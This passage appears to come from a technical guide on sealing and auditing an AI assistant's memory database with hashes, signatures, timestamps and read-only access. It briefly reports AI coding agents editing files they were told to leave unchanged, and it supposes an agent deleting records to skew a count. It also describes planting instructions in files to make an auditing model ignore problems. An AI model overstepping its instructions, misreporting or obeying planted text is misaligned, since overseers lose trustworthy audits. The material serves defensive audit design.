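Comparing only the final results would also have hidden the problem. The rules retried failed calls until they worked, so every run received the same final grade even when the steps differed. The experiment used no language model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a real agent's behaviour. A missing position in a random stream also matters more for resuming the agent than for reading its records.

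Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a different failure in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They restored its SQLite files, but the software kept using the version of the databases already in memory. There was no error message, and only a comparison of hashes revealed the problem. Auditors who restore a copy into the agent's own software should therefore restart the software and query it to confirm that it is reading the restored data, for example by requesting a record that exists only in that copy.

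### Append-only files under version control

Developers can make copying easier by designing the agent to never overwrite a record. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system like this for long-running agents. It keeps ten stores, including facts, tasks and emails, as text files with one record per line. To change a fact, the agent adds a new line, and the software works out the current state by reading the lines in order. An auditor can stop at any earlier line and see what the agent had stored at that point.

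The folder that holds these files is also a Git repository. Git is a version-control program that saves successive versions of files and identifies each version by a hash. Springdrift saves a version periodically and can send it to another machine. A copy elsewhere makes the record more trustworthy, because someone who controls the original machine can rewrite its Git history.

This solves the separate-log problem but not the timing problem. Anything the agent has written since the last saved version is in the working files but not yet in the Git history, so the auditors need both. Git also reads files one after another, so if the agent is writing at the same time, the saved version may contain a half-written last line or an email without its matching task. A damaged last line is easy to spot and discard, so it is a much smaller problem than a corrupt database.

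Auditors would also have to examine Springdrift's housekeeping, which merges similar cases, removes some old failures and, when two facts conflict, keeps the one with higher confidence. Brady writes that normal operation never changes or deletes a record. The code should show whether housekeeping adds a line to mark something as removed or rewrites the file. If it rewrites the file, the earlier content remains only in Git.

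The files are also a better source than the agent's own search tools. By default, Springdrift loads only the last 30 days of most records when it starts, so a search through the agent may miss older records that are still on disk. When it reads a fact, it also reduces the confidence value according to the fact's age, with a default half-life of 30 days. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 reads as 0.4 after 30 days, although the file is unchanged. An auditor who quotes a confidence value has to say whether it is the stored value or the age-adjusted value on a particular date.

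Brady's evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days, during which the detailed log grew to 24,035 entries. The deployment shows that the design can work, but it was too short to show how well such files hold up over years of use. Keeping every version also takes increasing amounts of space and makes it harder to erase personal information when a user asks.

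## Sealing the copy with hashes, signatures and outside timestamps

The auditors of the invented assistant now have the raw database files and a single-file copy for queries, and they must be able to show later that neither has changed. They do this mainly by recording a hash of each file and checking it again later. A matching hash convinces an outsider only if nobody who could have altered the data could also have replaced the hash.

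### What a hash guarantees

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`. Changing one bit turns `hello` into `Hello`, whose hash begins with `185f8db3`.

There are far more possible files than hash values, so some different files must share a hash. A hash function is secure if nobody can find them. Two properties matter for an audit:

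- Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has one file can find a different file with the same hash. It protects a sealed copy against later alteration. Trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts with SHA-256.
- Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different files with the same hash. It protects against the person who supplies the data, who could otherwise prepare two matching databases, hand over one for sealing and produce the other later. Any matching pair will do, so a search takes only about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

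MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer collision resistant. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now find one in seconds. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either function, so an old MD5 manifest is still reasonable evidence that no outsider altered an honest operator's file. It is weak evidence if the operator may be dishonest, because the unused space in a database file is a convenient place for the filler bytes that a collision needs. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises US government policy as permitting federal agencies to use the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256.

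AI systems have begun to find new attacks on cryptography, so auditors may reasonably ask how long SHA-256 will stay secure. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) expects no break in symmetric cryptography, the family that includes hash functions. The evidence concerns a cipher, AES, rather than SHA-256. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos improved an attack on a version of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling but found no attack on the full cipher, which has 10. Auditors who want extra protection can list a second hash for each file, made with a function of a different design, such as SHA3-256.

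### Building the manifest

A manifest for the invented audit could look like this. The hashes are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| File | Size in bytes | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| `raw/assistant.db` | 9,830,400 | `7c1f0e92` |
| `raw/assistant.db-wal` | 721,032 | `b46a83d5` |
| `raw/settings.json` | 2,114 | `19e7c40b` |
| `raw/instructions.txt` | 6,380 | `e05d92af` |
| `raw/versions-and-clock.txt` | 388 | `4ab8f316` |
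| `query/assistant.db` | 9,871,360 | `d3927b6e` |

The auditors save this list as a manifest file and hash that file, which gives `52f6a1c8`. They store this hash separately, because adding it to the manifest would change the manifest's hash.

Suppose someone later edits one memory in the query copy, changing "UTC+1" to "UTC+2". Only one byte changes and the file is still 9,871,360 bytes long, but its hash becomes `08ce54f1`, which doesn't match the manifest. If the person updates the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash becomes `a97d3b20`, which doesn't match the value the auditors kept. The auditors therefore only have to protect that one short value to detect changes to any of the six files.

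Anyone checking the copy should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise someone could add a second database to the folder and every listed file would still pass. The manifest itself also needs to be preserved byte for byte, because a text editor that converts line endings will change its hash even though every entry looks the same.

The most common mistake is to take the expected hash from the same folder as the data. Anyone who replaced the data could also have replaced the hash, and the check would still pass. In *Bounded Loops*, a paper on verifying agents' work, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this self-attestation, where the criterion is strict but the party being examined supplied the value. They found three such checks in their own software. Whoever reads the snapshot needs to get the manifest's hash from an independent source.

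### Hashing a file or its contents

The raw database and the query copy hold the same 1,000 memories once SQLite has read the log, but their file hashes differ. A file hash depends on every byte, including the page layout and any data left in unused space. A content hash covers only the tables and their rows.

SQLite's *The dbhash.exe Utility Program* describes a tool that computes a hash of a database's content, which stays the same after a `VACUUM`, a change of page size or journal mode, a rebuild of the indexes, or a copy through the backup interface. The tool uses SHA-1, so it is better suited to detecting accidental differences than to sealing a copy against a dishonest operator.

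Auditors can compute their own content hash with SHA-256:

1. List the tables and columns in a fixed order, and include their definitions in the data to hash.
2. Sort each table's rows by a permanent unique key, such as the memory's ID. Two databases may hold the same rows in a different order because a program inserted them differently. If a table has no such key, sort by the complete row.
3. Compare text byte by byte when sorting, so that a computer's language settings can't affect the order.
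4. Write every row in one fixed format, such as JSON in UTF-8 with alphabetical keys and no optional spaces. Specify how to write numbers, dates, binary data and missing values.
5. Hash the resulting text, and publish the script with the hash.

A guess about a time zone might become `{"id":412,"kind":"guess","text":"User is in UTC+1"}`. The punctuation matters because if the script joined the values without it, a row with "ab" and "c" would give the same bytes as a row with "a" and "bc".

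The seal should use file hashes, because the raw files may contain deleted memories that a content hash ignores. SQLite (2016) excludes free space from its content hash, so someone could wipe the remains of a deleted memory without changing that hash. A content hash is suited to comparing two copies that should hold the same records, even if one is in SQLite and the other in PostgreSQL. In the invented audit, matching content hashes for the query copy and a duplicate of the raw files would show that merging the log lost nothing. A copy of the main file alone, with its 965 memories, would fail this test.

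### Linking records in a hash chain

A manifest covers a copy from one moment. An agent's software can also protect its log continuously by linking each new record to the one before it. In the formula, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end:

```
h_0 = a fixed starting value
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)
```

Each hash depends on every earlier record. If someone edits tool call 3,000 in the assistant's log of 4,200 and changes nothing else, the stored hash for that call no longer matches the record. Deleting or reordering calls also breaks the chain.

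*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an agent may use, gives a practical example of a hash chain. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports whether the first fault is a gap in the numbers, a wrong link or an altered row. The hashes cover a digest of each payload rather than the encrypted payload itself, so the operator can erase personal data after the retention period without breaking the chain.

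A chain has a serious weakness if the person under suspicion has access to the log. They can edit tool call 3,000, recompute the 1,201 hashes from there to the end, and save a new, valid chain in a fraction of a second. They can also delete the last 200 calls, because a chain with its end cut off is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genetic design, acknowledges both problems in its own log. Its remedy for a shortened log is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. Its software can also mix a secret key into each hash, so that an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recompute valid hashes.

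The audit log in *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, is more exposed to tampering. The software only adds rows to the log, but the log is a table in an ordinary SQLite file, so anyone with write access to the file can change or delete them. Munirathinam plans to chain the rows and export them periodically to storage that prevents changes. The export matters more, since a person who can rewrite the file could rewrite the chain too. Brömme's earlier paper, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), makes the general point that the reader is still trusting the operator as long as the operator keeps the log in its own systems.

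If the assistant's software sends its latest hash to an outside party every hour, a dishonest operator can rewrite only the records made since the last export without risking detection.

### Proving that one record belongs to a set

Checking a record against the end of a chain requires everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. For four records:

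```
leaf_1 = H(0x00 || record_1), and likewise for records 2, 3 and 4
node_12 = H(0x01 || leaf_1 || leaf_2)
node_34 = H(0x01 || leaf_3 || leaf_4)
root = H(0x01 || node_12 || node_34)
```

The byte `0x00` marks a record and `0x01` marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

Suppose the auditors have sealed the root and want to prove that record 3 belongs to the set. They give the reader record 3, leaf_4 and node_12. The reader hashes record 3 to get leaf_3, combines it with leaf_4 to get node_34, and combines node_12 with node_34 to get a root. If this root matches the sealed one, record 3 was in the set. The reader never sees the other three records.

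The proof stays small as the set grows. For the assistant's 4,200 tool calls, the proof needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. Merkle trees are therefore useful for publishing the evidence for one audit finding without publishing a user's whole history.

Short records can still leak through their hashes. If record 4 is a guess about a time zone, the reader can hash every possible time zone and see which one gives leaf_4. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the auditors disclose that value only when they disclose the record.

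### Putting the seal out of reach

Whoever controls all the copies of a root or a manifest hash can replace it, as with the end of a chain. Auditors have four common ways to prevent this, and each requires the reader to trust someone different.

| Method | What it adds | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the manifest | The key belonged to the auditors and nobody else had it |
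| Trusted timestamp | The manifest existed by a stated time | The timestamping authority's clock, key and honesty |
| Public log | The manifest's hash is in a list that anyone can check | Independent people watch the log and compare what they see |
| Write-once storage | The files survive, along with their hashes | The provider enforces the lock, even against administrators |

The auditors sign the manifest with a private key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops the assistant's operator from replacing the manifest, but the auditors themselves could still change the data next month, sign a new manifest and backdate it.

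A trusted timestamp deals with that problem. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the auditors send only the manifest's hash, not the data, to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. A reader recomputes the hash and checks the token against the authority's public certificate. An authority could still lie about the time, so auditors can get tokens from two unrelated ones. A timestamp also helps if someone later steals the auditors' key, because it shows that the signature existed before the theft.

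Public logs spread trust more widely. Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that websites use, keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. People who compare roots can detect whether the log's operator has removed an entry or shown different histories to different people. Some systems use a blockchain for the same purpose. Brömme points out that publishing each entry immediately gives more precise times, but costs more and reveals more about when the agent was active.

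Write-once storage is the only one of the four that preserves the data itself. If the operator deletes the database, a hash can show that a different file is a fake but can't restore the original. Some products have a mode in which a privileged user can lift the lock early, so the auditors should record which mode they used.

In the invented audit, adding a signature and two timestamps and putting a copy in write-once storage would take little time. The operator should not hold the signing key or administer the storage account.

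Signatures may not last as long as hashes. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which use mathematics that should also withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The standards do not include Ed25519, a signature method that several agent-evidence tools use, or the methods behind most existing timestamps. Auditors who expect a seal to matter for years should add a signature under a finished NIST standard. A method described as "post-quantum" isn't necessarily enough, since Aumasson reports that Claude Mythos also weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future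 standard, cutting one version's estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108.

### Sealing an exchange between agents

A tool for investigating incidents between agents puts several of these techniques together. Agents from different organisations can find each other and exchange tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. After an incident, an investigator may have only saved records and no access to the other organisation's systems. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, built a way to seal and check such records offline:

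1. The software saves selected parts of an exchange as records, such as a request or a file that an agent returned. It also works out links between them, such as which request produced which file.
2. It writes each record and link as JSON in a fixed form, then hashes it together with a label for its type: D(label, data) = H(label || 0x00 || data).
3. It combines these hashes into a Merkle root.
4. It separately hashes the whole file.
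5. It signs a receipt that contains the root, the file's hash, the incident's identifier, the version of the rules and the time.

Hashing the whole file distinguishes between sets of records that have the same tree root. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the software duplicates the last one, so records A, B and C give the same root as A, B, C and a second C.

The verifier checks the signature, the file's hash and the root before it interprets anything. If any check fails, it rejects the trace. If all the checks pass but evidence is missing, it can return "inconclusive". Otherwise it reports either that the records are consistent with its rules or that they indicate a particular anomaly.

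Alshammari and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, with 20 attack runs and 20 harmless runs for each. In one test, for example, the agent fetched a web address that the policy prohibited in the attack runs and one that it allowed in the harmless runs. The verifier reported the expected anomaly in all 120 attack runs and no anomalies in the 120 harmless runs. All 240 signatures and roots were valid. The median check took 1.61 milliseconds, and in a separate test a trace with 1,000 hashes took about 31 milliseconds.

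The speed is encouraging, but the perfect score is less informative than it looks because the 240 runs cover only about a dozen situations. A small language model chose the agent's actions, and it chose the same action every time within each set of 20 runs. Alshammari and colleagues also did not systematically alter traces after signing them, so their claim that the verifier detects tampering rests on the known strength of SHA-256 and Ed25519. That strength supports the design well but doesn't rule out a programming error.

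Auditors can run the missing test on their own seal in a few minutes. They can make a duplicate, then flip one byte, delete a file, add a file and edit the manifest, confirming that the check fails each time. They should also substitute last month's sealed snapshot, which will pass because it is valid. Alshammari and colleagues note that investigators can detect such a substitution only by comparing the receipt with an independent record of which receipt to expect.

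### Tamper-evident features in commercial databases

Some databases can seal their own records. In 2004, Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg proposed that a database hash each transaction and send the result to an outside notary, and commercial products later adopted similar ideas. *SoK*, a survey by Lenard, Rasin and Wagner for the 2026 digital forensics conference DFRWS, compares three of these products.

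| Product | How it protects records | How someone checks them |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Server Ledger | Stores SHA-256 hashes of changes and can export them | With the exported hashes, without access to the server |
| Oracle Blockchain Tables | Accepts only new rows and links each to the previous one by hash | With functions inside the Oracle database |
| IBM Db2 with Hyperledger Fabric | Connects to a separate blockchain; still a preview feature | The survey lists no method in Db2 |

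As the survey's own comparison indicates, Ledger prevents undetected changes to a database's contents, and detection depends on the operator having exported the hashes to a place that the database administrator doesn't control. The survey's claim that Ledger almost eliminates the ability to alter those contents is therefore too strong. Oracle's built-in check is convenient for the operator, but an outsider who uses it has to trust the system under examination.

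Lenard and colleagues report that PostgreSQL and MySQL have no equivalent feature. They also found no common test for comparing the commercial products, because each vendor verifies records in its own way. They propose measuring how easily someone can check a proof without the vendor's tools. A plain manifest does well by that measure, since checking it requires only a program that computes SHA-256. The invented assistant uses SQLite, which the comparison leaves out, so its auditors have to make the seal outside the database anyway.

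### An open evidence package

A standard layout saves each audit from inventing its own. AgentDFIR, a small open-source tool for investigating AI agents, stores evidence in a folder with the extension `.adfir`:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| `raw/` | the evidence files, each with its own SHA-256 hash as its name |
| `manifest.json` | the original location and details of each file |
| `collection.jsonl` | a hash-chained log of the collection |
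| `chain-of-custody.jsonl` | a hash-chained log of who handled the evidence |
| `case.json` | the case, the investigator, the time zone and clock details |
| `SHA256SUMS` | the hashes of everything in the sealed part |
| `normalized/` and `detections/` | events and findings that the tool derives from the evidence |

When files are named by their hashes, identical files are stored only once. The original evidence also stays separate from the tool's interpretation of it, so an auditor can regenerate the list of events with a better version of the software without changing the sealed files.

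AgentDFIR hashes each file while copying it, so the hash matches the bytes in the package. It checks for files that changed during the copy and records every failure, such as a file it had no permission to read. It does not follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, because an attacker could plant one that pulled the user's private keys into the evidence. The tool can also collect from a disk image or a copied folder, so auditors can use it on files from a filesystem snapshot.

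According to the tool's documentation, the chained logs detect edits, deletions and forged additions. However, someone who can write to the whole package could hide a change by recomputing the hashes and rebuilding both logs and `SHA256SUMS`. The tool can sign packages with Ed25519, which would expose this unless the person has the key. The documentation describes no outside timestamp, so auditors should get one for the finished package themselves.

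### What a seal proves

Suppose the auditors take the snapshot at 14:00, finish hashing at 14:04 and receive a timestamp at 14:06. If a reader's recomputed hashes match, the copy has not changed since 14:06. The seal can't rule out a change between 14:00 and 14:06, so for those six minutes the reader relies on the chain of custody. That is a good reason to keep the gap short and have a second person present.

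The timestamp also doesn't show how long the data had existed. The operator could have written a session record a minute before the snapshot and dated it last March. Auditors can at least show that the manifest itself is recent by including in it a value nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing stock prices.

A dishonest operator could also seal several versions of a database, each with a valid timestamp, and later produce only the most flattering one. Announcing in advance when the snapshot will take place and where its hash will appear guards against this, because a second seal for the same moment would be conspicuous.

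A seal also cannot show that the agent left a record out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside timestamps, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A record that was false when the assistant wrote it, such as one of the 140 guesses, passes every check just as a true one does.

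## Giving auditors access that cannot change the copy

A program can change an SQLite database just by opening and closing it. When the last connection with write access closes, SQLite merges the write-ahead log into the main file and deletes the log. Suppose an auditor of the invented assistant opens `raw/assistant.db` in an ordinary database browser to count the memories. The browser shows the right number, 1,000, but once the auditor closes it, the main file no longer has the hash `7c1f0e92` and the log is gone. Forensic Focus' *SQLite Forensics* warns that standard SQLite browsers may merge the log automatically.

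### Layers of protection

The most important protection is a master copy that nobody opens in a database program. The auditors keep it in write-once storage and read it only to compute hashes or make duplicates. Everyone works on a duplicate, so a mistake damages only a file the auditors can replace in seconds. The other protections make such mistakes less likely.

With read-only storage, the operating system or the hardware rejects every attempt to write. Investigators who examine a physical disk often connect it through a write blocker, a device that passes on read commands but not write commands. Marking a file as read-only is weaker protection, because the file's owner can remove the mark.

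SQLite has no user accounts, but server databases such as PostgreSQL do. An administrator can create a role, an account with defined permissions, that can read tables but not change them. PostgreSQL also offers read-only transactions, which reject changes to ordinary tables. These only guard against accidents, because a user can start the next transaction in read-write mode. The role's permissions must therefore prevent deliberate changes. The administrator should also check which functions the role can call, since some run with their owner's permissions and could let the auditor change data.

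PostgreSQL can update housekeeping marks in its files even during an ordinary read, so the files' hashes may change when nobody has altered a record. The auditors should therefore check a server copy by hashing the contents of its tables.

### SQLite's read-only settings

SQLite has three settings that look like ways to open a database safely, and they work differently.

| Setting | What it blocks | What can go wrong |
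|---|---|---|
| `mode=ro` | Changes to the database through this connection | It can leave a new `-shm` file behind, or fail if it can't create one |
| `query_only` | Commands that change data, such as `INSERT` and `DELETE` | Closing the database can still merge the log |
| `immutable=1` | Changes to the database, and the creation of extra files | It ignores the write-ahead log |

The auditors should normally add `mode=ro` to the database's address, as in `file:assistant.db?mode=ro`. SQLite does not merge the log when a read-only connection closes.

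Using `query_only` to protect the log is unsafe, although *What Hides in the WAL* (2026), by the forensic tool developer bebinary4n6, recommends it as an alternative to a read-only address. According to SQLite's reference page, a database under `query_only` "is not truly read-only" and a program can still run a checkpoint. The connection keeps its write access, so closing it can still merge the log into the database. Anyone who can type a query can also turn the setting off.

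According to SQLite's *Uniform Resource Identifiers*, programs recognise addresses of this kind only if the developer has enabled the feature. In Python, an auditor who leaves out the option `uri=True` creates an empty database whose name is the whole address, including `?mode=ro`. SQLite also ignores unrecognised parameters, so a typing error such as `mod=ro` opens the database with write access and gives no warning. The auditors can test for write access by trying to add a row to a spare duplicate and confirming that SQLite rejects the change.

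### How the immutable setting hides 35 memories

With the `immutable` setting, SQLite assumes the file cannot change, so it skips locking and doesn't check for changes. The setting leaves no extra files behind, which is why Mozilla uses it in Firefox's code for reading other programs' databases.

The auditors of the invented assistant could easily end up using `immutable=1`. They put the raw files on read-only storage and try to open the database with `mode=ro`. This fails because SQLite needs the `-shm` file to find pages in the log. The auditors didn't copy that file, and SQLite can't create it on read-only storage. They search for the error and find a post on SQLite's own forum that recommends adding `immutable=1` for this situation. The database opens and shows 965 memories, 120 of them guesses. The other 35 memories are missing because they are in the log beside the main file, and SQLite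 has not read the log.

Neither the hashes nor the integrity check would reveal the error, just as with a copy of the main file alone. The definition of `immutable` on SQLite's page doesn't mention the log, but the source code shows that SQLite treats an immutable file like a temporary one and doesn't look for a log.

Midnight Commander's developers adopted SQLite's `immutable` setting to stop the file manager's database viewer from creating extra files. The person who proposed the change then pointed out that the viewer would ignore the log, and suggested using `immutable` only when no log file exists. This is a good rule for auditors too, as long as they know the log is absent because SQLite merged it and not because somebody forgot to copy it.

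In the invented audit, the solution is to copy the main file and the log together into a folder where SQLite can create files, then open the copy there with `mode=ro`. The copy shows 1,000 memories.

The single-file copy for queries is still set to use a write-ahead log, because the backup interface copies the original's settings as well as its data. SQLite's documentation recommends switching a database to `journal_mode=DELETE` before putting it on read-only media. This changes the file, so the auditors have to do it before they compute the hash for the manifest. After the switch, the query copy needs no companion files, and opening it with either `mode=ro` or `immutable=1` gives the full count.

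### Hashing before and after each session

A short routine shows whether a session changed the working copy:

1. Copy the files from the master into a new folder and compare their hashes with the manifest.
2. Open the database with `mode=ro` and confirm that it has 1,000 memories.
3. Run the queries, and save their text and results.
4. Close every program that has the database open.
5. Hash the files again and list everything in the folder.
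6. Record both sets of hashes, the times, the auditor's name and the software versions in the chain of custody.

The fourth step has to come before the fifth because SQLite merges the log into the main file when the database closes. If an auditor computes the hashes while a browser is still open, the hashes can match and the main file can still change a second later.

A new `-shm` file is harmless. If the main file or the log has changed, the auditors should keep the altered copy, make a fresh one and rerun the session's queries. They can also compare content hashes. If the hashes match, SQLite probably merged the log and the session's results are still correct. If they differ, somebody changed the records.

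The count in the second step matters as much as the hashes, which would also match if the auditor saw only 965 memories.

The tool also needs testing. bebinary4n6's program comes with 14 tests of whether it is safe to use on evidence, including checks that it leaves the source files unchanged, works on read-only media and gives the same output each time. Few database browsers come with tests like these, so auditors who prefer an ordinary browser should first try it on a duplicate with a full log.

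### When the auditor is an AI agent

AI agents can search a large store much faster than a person, but telling an agent not to change anything does not guarantee that it won't. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked two commercial coding agents to audit a release of the researchers' software without making changes. One agent edited three source files and created four editor-configuration paths. The other, which was reading the same folder at the time, logged that the line counts it had recorded no longer matched.

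The team lost no work, because they had saved the folder in version control beforehand. But the unreviewed edits affected a security boundary, and for a while neither agent's findings were reliable. This single incident doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues now recommend giving each auditor its own Git worktree, a separate folder containing one fixed version of the files, and keeping it until the auditor has finished. In one audit, somebody removed the folder early and the auditing agent continued from what it had already read. This made its report less reliable, and readers could not tell this from the report.

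They also treat an agent's proposed fix as a finding to check rather than a change to accept. In a later round, they discarded an agent's edits and reproduced all four of its findings themselves. One test written from the agent's report passed even without the fix, so it could not have detected the fault.

A worktree stops agents from editing one another's files, but it shares its version history with the original repository, so an agent could still change that history. A completely separate copy is safer. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) uses one to test AI agents on questions about a company's security, such as which former employees can still log in. The copy is an SQLite snapshot with 44 tables covering the company's accounts, permissions and cloud services.

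The agent has two tools, one that lists the tables and one that runs a query. Each task gets its own disposable copy of the snapshot, so the agent can run any SQL command, even one that deletes every table, without changing the shared snapshot. The largest version has only about 36,000 rows, so making a copy for each of the 127 tasks takes few resources.

Using disposable copies is more dependable than trying to block dangerous commands, since a rule like Agarwal and Jain's can miss some. The copies also let an agent build temporary tables, which can make a complicated question easier to answer.

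Giving an agent a disposable copy protects the snapshot, but the agent can still get a wrong answer by changing the copy. If an agent auditing the invented assistant deleted some duplicate memories from its copy and then counted the guesses, it could report 131 instead of 140. The benchmark's software records every query, so a reader could find the deletion. In an audit, it would be simpler to rerun the agent's final queries on a fresh copy opened with `mode=ro`.

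### Letting outsiders check confidential data

The assistant's memories may contain health details, passwords or messages from people who never agreed to an audit. Engelberg and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing companies whose data follows the patterns of real ones. Auditors can't use invented data, because they have to examine what this particular assistant stored.

The operator could release a redacted copy or let outsiders work on the full copy under supervision. More recently, *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposed having a language model examine the data inside protected hardware and answer an outsider's questions. All three approaches limit what the outsider can check.

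| Method | What the outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted copy | Any query that doesn't need the hidden content, as often as they like | The redaction changed only what it was supposed to |
| Supervised access on site | Any query on the full copy, during the visit | The host's computer runs the programs correctly |
| Agentic Witnessing | A limited number of true-or-false questions | The hardware and the model's judgement |

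**Redacted copies** can still contain deleted text. SQLite can leave it in the database file, and although the `secure_delete` setting overwrites it, the built-in search indexes may keep traces, according to SQLite's documentation. Running `VACUUM` afterwards doesn't remove these traces, because it copies the index tables along with the rest. The safest method is to create a new database, copy only the approved content into it and build any search index from that.

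Redaction should replace text and keep the rows. If the auditors replace each sensitive memory with "[removed]" but leave its label, a reader can still count 1,000 memories and see that 140 are labeled as guesses, but can't judge whether those labels are right without the text. Names need consistent substitutes, such as "Person 7", so that a reader can follow one person through several records. A plain hash of the name doesn't hide it well, because a reader can hash likely names and look for a match, as with a short record in a Merkle tree.

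The redacted file also has a different hash from the sealed one, so a reader can't confirm that it came from the sealed snapshot. The auditors can list both hashes and publish the redaction script, but only someone with the full copy can rerun it. If they sealed a Merkle root of the records at the start, they can at least prove that each unredacted record belongs to the original set.

**Supervised access** lets one outsider make a much stronger check by hashing the full copy, comparing the result with a seal they obtained independently, and reading the text of all 140 guesses. Other readers must rely on that person's account. The host also learns which records interested the visitor and may want to approve the visitor's notes before they leave the building. They should agree in advance that the host can remove personal details from the notes but not conclusions. A later section covers the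 terms under which researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined an AI company's systems.

**Agentic Witnessing** relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it while it runs. The hardware can sign a statement that identifies the program. The data's owner first hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. An outside auditor then sends a question to a language model agent running in the protected environment. The agent can list, search and read the owner's files, but it can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". If a file's hash doesn't match the list, the audit stops.

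Each exchange goes into a hash chain that the owner and the agent both sign. The agent's reasons go into an encrypted report that only the owner can open, so the outsider gets a signed answer with no explanation.

Limiting the number of questions limits how much information can leak. A question with four possible answers reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but more than enough to learn a personal fact. Five yes-or-no questions can identify one of 24 time zones, and a single question can reveal whether a user has a certain illness. The limit applies to each session separately, so the owner also has to restrict the number of sessions.

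Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each audit consisted of five questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. When the outsider's side had the wrong paper, the system correctly reported in all 21 cases that the code didn't implement it. This was an easy test because papers chosen at random tend to have little in common. During development, the system also detected that Rowstron's own code lacked the question limit described in the draft paper, which is stronger evidence that it works.

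Three of the five questions were about code quality, so the choice of paper should have made little difference to the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases but did not check every answer by hand. An outsider who receives only a one-word answer can't tell whether it is borderline.

The prototype also lacked some of the protection the design is meant to provide. Rowstron's processor didn't have the necessary feature, so the prototype used software in place of the protected hardware. The model ran on an outside provider's servers, which received parts of the data. A smaller model could run entirely inside the protected environment, but it would probably give worse answers.

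A dishonest owner could also plant instructions in the files, telling the model to ignore problems. The design doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record that the agent read the file, which could serve as evidence in court. An owner could prepare a cleaner set of files before the audit, so the program should compare the signed list with a seal published earlier.

Protected hardware could produce the invented audit's main figures without a language model. It could run the published query on the sealed database and return the number 140, which requires no judgement. A model would be more useful for questions such as whether a memory labelled as a guess has any support in the transcripts.

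The auditors could also combine the two simpler methods by publishing a redacted copy that anyone can query and having one outsider visit to run the same queries on the full copy. If the queries count 1,000 memories, 140 guesses and 52 completed sessions in both copies, the redaction has not changed those figures. The visitor can also rerun the redaction script and check that it produces the published file.

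## Writing queries that return the same answer every time

Two people with the same verified copy of the assistant's database can still get different figures if they write different queries. When counting completed sessions, one might include every session marked as completed, while the other leaves out those with failed tool calls. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for every package of evidence to include saved queries, so that reviewers don't each make up their own audit procedure.

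### What an entry contains

Researchers face a similar problem when they cite part of a scientific database that keeps changing. *Identification of Reproducible Subsets for Data Citation, Sharing and Re-Use* (Rauber, Asmi and colleagues, 2016) makes 14 recommendations for doing so. The operator keeps old versions of the records and stores each cited query with its time, a hash of its text and a hash of its result. Anyone can then rerun the query on the data as it was at that time and compare the hashes. A sealed snapshot makes the old versions unnecessary, but most of the information stored with each query is just as useful in an audit.

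| Part of the entry | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One sentence in plain language | The query runs correctly but answers a different question |
| Query text | The exact text, not a description of it | Readers reconstruct the query differently |
| Snapshot | The hash of the file the auditors queried | A reader uses a copy from another day |
| Software | The database program, any scripts, and their versions | A different version gives a different result |
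| Expected result | A number, or a hash of the rows | A reader can't tell whether the rerun matched |
| Population | How many records the query examined, and how many there should have been | Nobody notices that records were missing |

Rauber and colleagues say that a simple software update usually doesn't change results, but they still recommend checking every stored query after each update. The version matters more if a language model did some of the work. If the auditors used a model to decide which memories were guesses, for example, running it again could produce different labels. They should therefore save the labels in a table, record the model's version and have the published query count the saved labels.

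### Three entries for the invented assistant

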